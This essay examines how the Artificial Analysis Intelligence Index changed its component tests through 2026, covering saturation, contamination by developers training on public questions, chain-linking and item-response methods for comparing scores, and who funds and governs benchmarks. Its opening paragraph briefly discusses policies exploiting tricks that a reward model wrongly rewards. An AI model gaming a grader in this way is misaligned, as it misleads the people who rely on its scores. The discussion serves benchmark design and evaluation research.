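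Writing new questions in the old format does not fix the grader's weaknesses. Gao and colleagues consider retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning. They calculate that dividing the same total distance d among k successive reward models would raise the final gold score by βd log k. They did not test this, and it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first. The benefit comes from training each new model on fresh human judgements, which can teach it to give low scores to tricks that the last one wrongly rewarded. For a benchmark, the closest equivalent is to revise the grading along with the questions.

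Esposito and Zhang argue that renewal becomes more expensive as models improve, because fewer experts can write questions that the leading models fail. This follows in their model because they assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. Their evidence that such experts are scarce is data from micro1 on more than 1,000 professionals. The company supplies expert labour and would benefit if evaluators paid more for it. The argument is plausible for questions with known answers, because someone has to be able to work those answers out. It applies less to open problems such as the Erdős conjectures, where a computer can check a proof that no expert has found.

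ARC-AGI-3 is another partial exception. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and people could solve every game. It paid them $115 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game completed. In July 2026, the strongest score OpenAI could report under the official conditions was 7.8%, from GPT-5.6 Sol, so a test can be hard for AI without questions that only experts can answer. But in September, Astra reached 62.7% under the Standard harness and almost 100% under the other harness. When scores rise that fast, a new version once a year may come too late, and the maintainer has to start work on the next set of questions before launching the current one.

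## Changing the parts while keeping scores comparable

Replacing part of a composite index changes every model's score even though the models stay the same, so comparing scores from before and after the change can make AI seem to have got worse. In January 2026 the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, because the company had replaced three tests with three harder ones. The Substack blogger datamager points out that the top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 the following summer, although OpenAI had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in between.

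The index is a weighted average of tests that Artificial Analysis runs itself under the same conditions for every model. It is also a target, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes it as a scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite.

### What entered and left the index

Artificial Analysis publishes a version history that goes back to January 2024. It doesn't list the individual tests for versions 1.0 to 2.0, but it gives the changes from August 2025 onwards.

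| Version | Start | Entered | Left | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.3 | January 2024 | Not listed | Not listed | None |
| 2.0 | 11 February 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | None |
| 2.1 | 5 August 2025 | AIME 2025, IFBench | AIME 2024, MATH-500 | None |
| 2.2 | 6 August 2025 | AA-LCR | – | None |
| 3.0 | 2 September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | – | To cover agents |
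| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | Saturation, according to press reports |
| 4.1 | 16 June 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench | Saturation (IFBench); harder and more realistic tasks (the others) |
| 4.2 | 4 September 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | Saturation; more private questions |
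| 4.3 | September 2026 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | A private test set; a newer version |
| 5.0 | 27 October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 (hard subset) | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | More private questions; refined versions of old tests |
| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | – | – | Better grading of CritPt v2 |

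Artificial Analysis therefore changed the list of tests eight times in under 15 months. Nine tests both joined and left during that period.

| Test | What it covers | Time in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work at a computer's command line | About 3 months |
| τ³-Banking | Customer service for a bank | About 3 months |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | About 5 months |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Work at a computer's command line | 9 months |
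| τ²-Bench Telecom | Customer service for a phone company | 9 months |
| GDPval-AA | Office work in 44 occupations | Nearly 10 months |
| CritPt, first version | Research problems in physics | Nearly 10 months |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 10 months |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | Nearly 15 months |

The median test lasted a little over nine months. This understates how long a test usually lasts because it leaves out tests still in use, such as AA-Omniscience. Some replacements were new editions of the same test. Still, a test can be dropped quickly. GDPval-AA had the largest weight in June 2026, at 20%, but was down to 10% in early September and gone by the end of October.

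The stated reasons for the changes shifted over the year. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also cited preventing gaming, and said that private test sets now had 40% of the weight, double the earlier share. AutomationBench-AA added 5% a little later, with the announcement of version 4.3. Version 5 raised the private share to 60%.

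### Version 5 and the open models

In its announcement of version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46.

Some accounts give a lead of 13 points and say that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to ninth. The extra point probably comes from Gemini 4 Carbon. Google announced the model on 28 October, a day after version 5 appeared, and said it scored 59, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. The company's announcement lists Anthropic and OpenAI models in the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in sixth, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was seventh at best. That is consistent with ninth place but does not confirm it or the earlier fourth place.

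The details of the change fit poorly with the explanation that developers of open models had trained on public questions, although the change looks like evidence for it. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, argues that version 5 removed scores that developers had earned by optimising for public tests.

Private tests already had 45% of the weight, and their share rose to 60%. The 15 added points equal the weight of one test, FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 coding tasks from the company Cognition, marked by whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on it, but the open models did about as well as Google's. IT之家 reports scores of 28% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, 25.7% for Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. With 132 tasks, a score near 28% has a standard error of up to four points, so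 these three results are effectively a tie.

The same article says the gaps were most glaring on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, both of which are public. On HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. At a weight of 10%, that difference accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. A public test can still expose gaming if it is too new for anyone to have trained on it. That may be true of Terminal-Bench-Science, but it is less likely to be true of HLE-Diamond because Humanity's Last Exam had been public since early 2025.

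Version 5 also widened the gap between a single model's scores at different reasoning effort settings, which users can choose. Between the lowest and highest settings, the gap for Claude Sonnet 5.5 grew from 20 points on version 4.3 to 29 on version 5, and the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol doubled to 20. Contamination cannot easily explain this, because a model has the same training data at every setting. Longer reasoning evidently raises scores more on the new tasks, which would widen gaps between models as well. If the lead over open models had grown in the same proportion, it would have gone from 3 points to between 4 and 6, so something else must have contributed. That could be gaming or a real weakness of open models in scientific work, which had less weight before.

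New models complicate the comparison further. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro four days before version 5 and had not yet released its weights. Among models people could download, the best score was 32, shared by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. By that definition, the gap was 26 points.

#### A comparison that would isolate contamination

Artificial Analysis could start by scoring the same models, at the same effort settings, on both versions. It could then change one thing at a time, first the weights and then each test, and record how much the gap changes each time. These amounts depend somewhat on the order of the changes, so it should try several orders. This would remove the effect of new models and show which tests widened the gap, but not why they did.

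To find out why, the maintainer needs two sets of questions that differ only in whether developers could see them. The cleanest method is to write one large set, assign each question at random to a public or a private half, publish the public half, and test later models on both. Suppose a closed model scores 70% on the public half and 66% on the private half, while an open model scores 67% and 54%. The gap is 3 points in public and 12 in private. The difference between those gaps is

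(66 − 54) − (70 − 67) = 9 points.

Since the task, grading and weights are the same in both halves, the extra 9 points would be evidence that the open model benefited more from exposure to the public questions. With 600 questions in each half, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The standard error of the difference between the gaps is about 4 points if the errors are independent, so even an effect this large would be only moderately certain. Artificial Analysis may already have some of the material for this comparison, since AutomationBench has both public tasks and a private set.

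The comparison detects only an advantage on the public questions themselves, so the maintainer would still need the equal-training test to detect practice on the format.

### Chain-linking

A maintainer who changes the tests can still keep a continuous record of scores. The simplest method is chain-linking, which statisticians use for price indices when shoppers start buying different goods. The maintainer scores some models on both the old and the new index and uses those scores to convert between the two scales.

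Suppose model A scores 50 on the old index and 30 on the new one, while model B scores 60 and 39. The link factor is the new score divided by the old:

- for A, 30 / 50 = 0.60
- for B, 39 / 60 = 0.65

A's and B's factors differ, so the converted scores depend on which model provides the link. If the factors were equal, the new index would just be the old one on a smaller scale. Model C scored 40 on the old index, and its developer withdrew it before the change. Its converted score is 24 with A's factor and 26 with B's. Model D came out later and scored 45 on the new index, which converts to 75 on the old scale with A's factor and 69 with B's.

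Multiplying by a factor also assumes that zero on one index corresponds to zero on the other. A harder test rarely works like that, since a weak model may score 15 on the old tests and nothing on the new ones. The maintainer could instead draw a straight line through A and B:

new score = 0.9 × old score − 15.

This puts C at 21 and D at about 67. D's score on the old scale could therefore be anywhere from 67 to 75, a range almost as wide as the 10-point gap between A and B. A line through two models also fits perfectly even if the true relation is curved. With 20 or 30 models, the maintainer could measure how far they scatter around the line and publish that as the uncertainty of the link.

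Real link factors can vary more than those in the example. datamager recovered old leaderboards from the Internet Archive and found that one version change had cut the published scores by about 30% on average and by 50% for the worst-hit model. An old score of 60 would become 42 with the average factor of 0.7, but 30 with the worst factor of 0.5. Errors also accumulate over several changes. Four links that are each off by 4% are together off by about 8% if the errors are independent, and by 17% if they all go in the same direction.

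Gaming can also make a link misleading. Suppose 6 of A's 50 points on the old index came from leaked answers, and the new tests are private. Without those 6 points, A's conversion factor is 30/44, or 0.68. A maintainer who doesn't know about the leak will use 0.60 and overestimate how hard the new tests are. If an ungamed new model scores 39, its score will then convert to 65 on the old scale instead of 57, which overstates progress by eight points. The maintainer can limit this error by linking through many models from different developers, taking the median factor, and leaving out models with suspicious scores.

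Running all the old models on the new tests is a poor substitute for keeping the old scores, because hard tests measure weak models badly. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a blog post by yaroslavvb, used version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index to trace open models back to early 2024. The index ranked Solar Mini, a small model, above stronger open models of the time, including Mixtral 8×7B and Llama 2 70B, because all of them scored near the bottom of the scale. Developers also withdraw commercial models, and then nobody can run them on new tests. The maintainer therefore has to do the overlapping runs while the old models are still available.

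### Linking through ability and difficulty

Chain-linking converts whole indices. The Epoch Capabilities Index links individual benchmarks, so models don't all have to take the same ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it uses item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicts model m's score on benchmark b, as a fraction between 0 and 1, from the formula

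score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. Only the difference between C and D matters, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and Epoch can choose a convenient scale.

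One shared model can connect two benchmarks, as an example with invented scores shows. The old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, the new one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1.

1. Model R takes both tests and scores 73% on the old one. According to the formula, its ability is about 1.
2. R scores 27% on the new benchmark, which means its ability is about 1 below that benchmark's difficulty. The new difficulty is therefore 2.
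3. Model P took only the old test and scored 50%, so its ability is 0.
4. Model Q took only the new test and also scored 50%, so its ability is 2.

P and Q got the same score on different tests, but the method shows that Q is much stronger. It predicts that Q would score 88% on the old test and P only 12% on the new one. In practice the slope is also unknown, so each new benchmark needs at least two shared models of different ability, and preferably many more.

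When a harder benchmark is added, low scores on it produce a high estimate of its difficulty rather than lower estimates of the models' abilities. Ordinary replacement therefore doesn't cause a sudden drop like the one from 73 to 50. But the method has trouble with scores near 0% or 100%. The estimated difference in ability between models with 1 and 3 right answers out of 100 is about as large as that between models scoring 50% and 75%, so two lucky guesses can have a large effect.

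#### What gaming does to the estimates

Suppose R would have scored 62% on the old benchmark, but leaked answers raised its score to 73%. R's true ability is then about 0.5, and the new benchmark's true difficulty is 1.5. The method still estimates them as 1 and 2, so it puts Q's ability at 2 instead of 1.5. As with chain-linking, gaming the old test makes the new one look too hard, which overstates the ability of every model that took only the new one. With dozens of shared models, one inflated score has little effect on the estimated difficulty and is easy to spot because it lies far above the fitted curve.

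Gaming is harder to detect when every developer does it. If all developers gain equally from a leaked benchmark, the method treats the benchmark as easy, and its ability estimates stay about right. But if each new generation of models has seen more of the answers, the method can't distinguish the rising scores from rising ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests using the method to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress, but a sudden increase in gaming across several benchmarks could look like one.

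Gaming can also distort a benchmark's estimated slope. If developers of weaker models do most of the gaming, scores on the benchmark move closer together, so the method estimates a shallower slope and gives the benchmark less influence over the ability estimates. If developers of the leading models do most of it, the estimated slope is too steep and the corrupted benchmark gains influence. Epoch AI publishes an interval around each model's ability estimate, but the interval doesn't account for gaming because the formula has no term for it.

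It also estimates only one ability per model. In Epoch's own analysis of Claude's profile, the main component accounts for only about half the variation between models. A model that is unusually good at operating software will therefore get a higher estimate if most of its results come from tests of that skill.

#### Fixed or revised histories

Epoch refits its whole statistical model as new results come in, so an old model's score can change when someone adds a benchmark or another model's result. By contrast, datamager built an index on Artificial Analysis's data in which each model keeps the score it first received. OpenAI's o1 is fixed at 1,200, and new benchmarks are fitted to the existing scores. This design guarantees that adding benchmarks does not change old scores. A more informative test was to measure the same models again under a new set of tests, which moved their scores by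 no more than about 1%. These results come from a blog post whose code is not public.

Leaving past scores unchanged is convenient for people who quote them, but it preserves mistakes. If someone discovers in 2027 that a 2025 model trained on leaked answers, its inflated score will stay in a fixed index, and every later benchmark calibrated on that model will contain part of the error. A maintainer could publish both a fixed series and a revised one, as statistical offices do with economic data.

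Artificial Analysis now also keeps two measures. Alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index, it launched a Progress Index, which uses item response theory to place language models released since November 2022 on one scale. Its *AI Trends* uses the Progress Index to chart progress over time but still uses the Intelligence Index to chart today's leaders. This division is sensible because buyers want current tests weighted for current work, while people studying progress want a stable scale. Most headlines still use the Intelligence Index, so the Progress Index does little to change what developers aim at.

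A linked scale also makes it possible to measure the gap between open and closed models in months. Epoch finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. yaroslavvb estimates a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.4 on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. On datamager's scale, Kimi K3 was 54 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, or between one and two months at the blogger's two estimates of the rate of progress. The three estimates concern different models and dates, but they are much easier to compare than points on three indices. Artificial Analysis could do the same for version 5 by finding when a closed model first reached the ability that earns 46 points. If the lag in months were about the same as on version 4.3, the jump in the gap from 3 points to 12 would mostly reflect a stretched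 scale.

### When to replace a part

A fixed schedule is the easiest rule to defend. If the maintainer announces that new tests will arrive every January, for example, nobody can accuse it of timing changes to favour anyone, and test writers and developers can plan. But AI progress is irregular. With yearly changes, IFBench would have stayed in the index after it had stopped separating the leading models, and the maintainer might have had to remove a test that still worked.

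A saturation trigger instead replaces a test when scores reach a set threshold. The AI Transformation Gap Index paper proposes a threshold of 90%, with a 90-day overlap between the old and new tests. The overlap provides models scored on both tests, which are needed to link the two sets of scores. Setting the threshold in advance leaves little room for favouritism.

Such a trigger can fire too late or too early. Faulty tasks may have capped scores on SWE-bench Verified at about 84% for models that hadn't seen the solutions, in which case a 90% rule would have kept the benchmark in place indefinitely. Contamination can push scores over 90% on a test that is still hard for models that haven't seen it. The rule works better if the maintainer also starts a review when the top models' scores become too close to tell apart, whatever those scores are, and audits the questions before acting.

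Ninety days is also a long time at the current pace, since Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking spent only about 90 days in the index altogether. Starting the search for a replacement at 90% would be too late if the new test takes six months to build. datamager suggests that the maintainer instead replace any test it expects to saturate within six months, let no test make up more than 40% of the measurement, and keep at least three tests that are too hard for the best models. Only two tests were that hard when the post came out.

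Forecasts of when a test will saturate are also uncertain. The post estimates that the best models gain between 302 and 519 points a year. If a test will saturate when they have gained another 260 points, it will last six months at the faster rate and ten at the slower one. Both rates are based on recent progress, and a sudden advance could saturate the test in less than six months.

The post also forecast how long each test in version 4.1 would last. Artificial Analysis replaced or removed all six tests below within months, including two forecast to last past 2028.

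| Test | Forecast date of saturation | What Artificial Analysis did |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Already saturated | Removed it in September 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | About October 2026 | Replaced it in September 2026 |
| AA-LCR | Early 2027 | Removed it in October 2026 |
| CritPt | Early 2027 | Replaced it with a harder private version in October 2026 |
| τ³-Banking | After 2028 | Replaced it in September 2026 |
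| SciCode | After 2028 | Removed it in October 2026 |

The forecasts may have been wrong, but saturation was clearly not the company's only consideration. It also wanted private questions and more realistic work, and a saturation trigger would have given it no reason to remove τ³-Banking. The best argument for the maintainer's discretion is that people can respond to a leak, a faulty grader or a better test, even one that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

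Discretion also lets the maintainer see how models score before deciding which tests count. Artificial Analysis says it held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches, then brought some forward because frontier models were improving so quickly. Version 4.2 came out on 4 September, one day after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which came second to Claude Fable 5.1 on the new version. Nothing suggests that the company wanted to help or harm any developer, but a developer whose model dropped in the ranking would have no way to check that.

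A workable compromise is to have published conditions trigger a review but let people decide whether to change the test. They must give reasons and follow a fixed timetable. The maintainer can apply a change only to models released after its announcement, unless the old test has leaked or proved faulty. Existing models would still be run on the new test so that old and new scores can be compared, but their official ranks would not change.

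### Who decides, who pays and what to announce

The maintainer makes many decisions that affect scores without changing the tests. AA-Briefcase, which sets office projects and makes up 15% of the index, gives models Elo ratings, a scale also used in chess. Artificial Analysis converts a rating into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,900 becomes 70%. It reserves the right to update these reference values as models improve. If it divided by 2,500 instead, the same rating would become 56%, and the model would lose 2.1 points on the index, which is more than the one-point lead Claude Opus 5.5 held in version 5.

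Graders can change too, and sometimes the maintainer has no choice. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge AA-Briefcase, on which those companies' models compete. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three to limit any bias towards models from a judge's own family. But the companies also decide when to withdraw the judges. In version 4.0, Artificial Analysis had to replace the graders of two tests because Google had retired the models it was using. When it upgraded several graders in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores and largely unchanged rankings. CritPt improved its grading in November, and Artificial Analysis then graded every model again. It was right to do so, because otherwise scores from different graders would have appeared under one heading.

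Outside suppliers also have influence. Cognition, which sells coding agents, built FrontierCode, and the data company Surge AI built GDP.pdf. According to IT之家, Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on the same day that version 5 gave it 15% of the weight. Outsiders had no time to audit it beforehand, and OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Pro shows how much an audit can reveal. A trial period with zero weight would have let people look for faults and given the maintainer overlapping scores.

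Running two versions side by side requires funding, because each new model must be tested twice and tests of agents are expensive. Among the ten highest-scoring models on version 5, the average cost per task ranged from $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1. Building the tests is even more expensive and less predictable. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than anyone knows how to create meaningful tests for frontier models.

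Artificial Analysis earns part of its income from subscriptions to its full reports. Subscribers benefit from accurate results, which is an advantage over funding from a single developer. But a subscriber may also have a model on the index, so a maintainer should disclose how much of its income comes from the developers it ranks. A fund to which all developers contribute fixed shares would weaken each developer's influence, as long as none could choose the tests or withdraw its money after a bad result.

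Before a change, the maintainer should announce the date, the reasons, the new weights, the conversion formulas, the graders and the length of the overlap. It should also name the models that will link the versions, because choosing them afterwards would let it choose how much progress appears. It should not describe new private tasks in enough detail for developers to practise the format for three months. The September announcement similarly disclosed that the private share would rise again in version 5 but did not describe the tasks.

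Advance notice also matters to people who reuse the scores, because every change of weights makes work for them. Raschka, for example, copies the official score into an online gallery of language models and adds a profile based on the version 5.0 weights, warning readers not to try to rebuild the total from it. Such users also need the old results, but Artificial Analysis no longer shows its earlier leaderboards, so datamager had to recover them from the Internet Archive. A maintainer can avoid this by keeping every version online with its scores, weights and graders. It can also keep running a retired test, as Artificial Analysis said it would with IFBench, so that results from later models still provide a link to the old scale.
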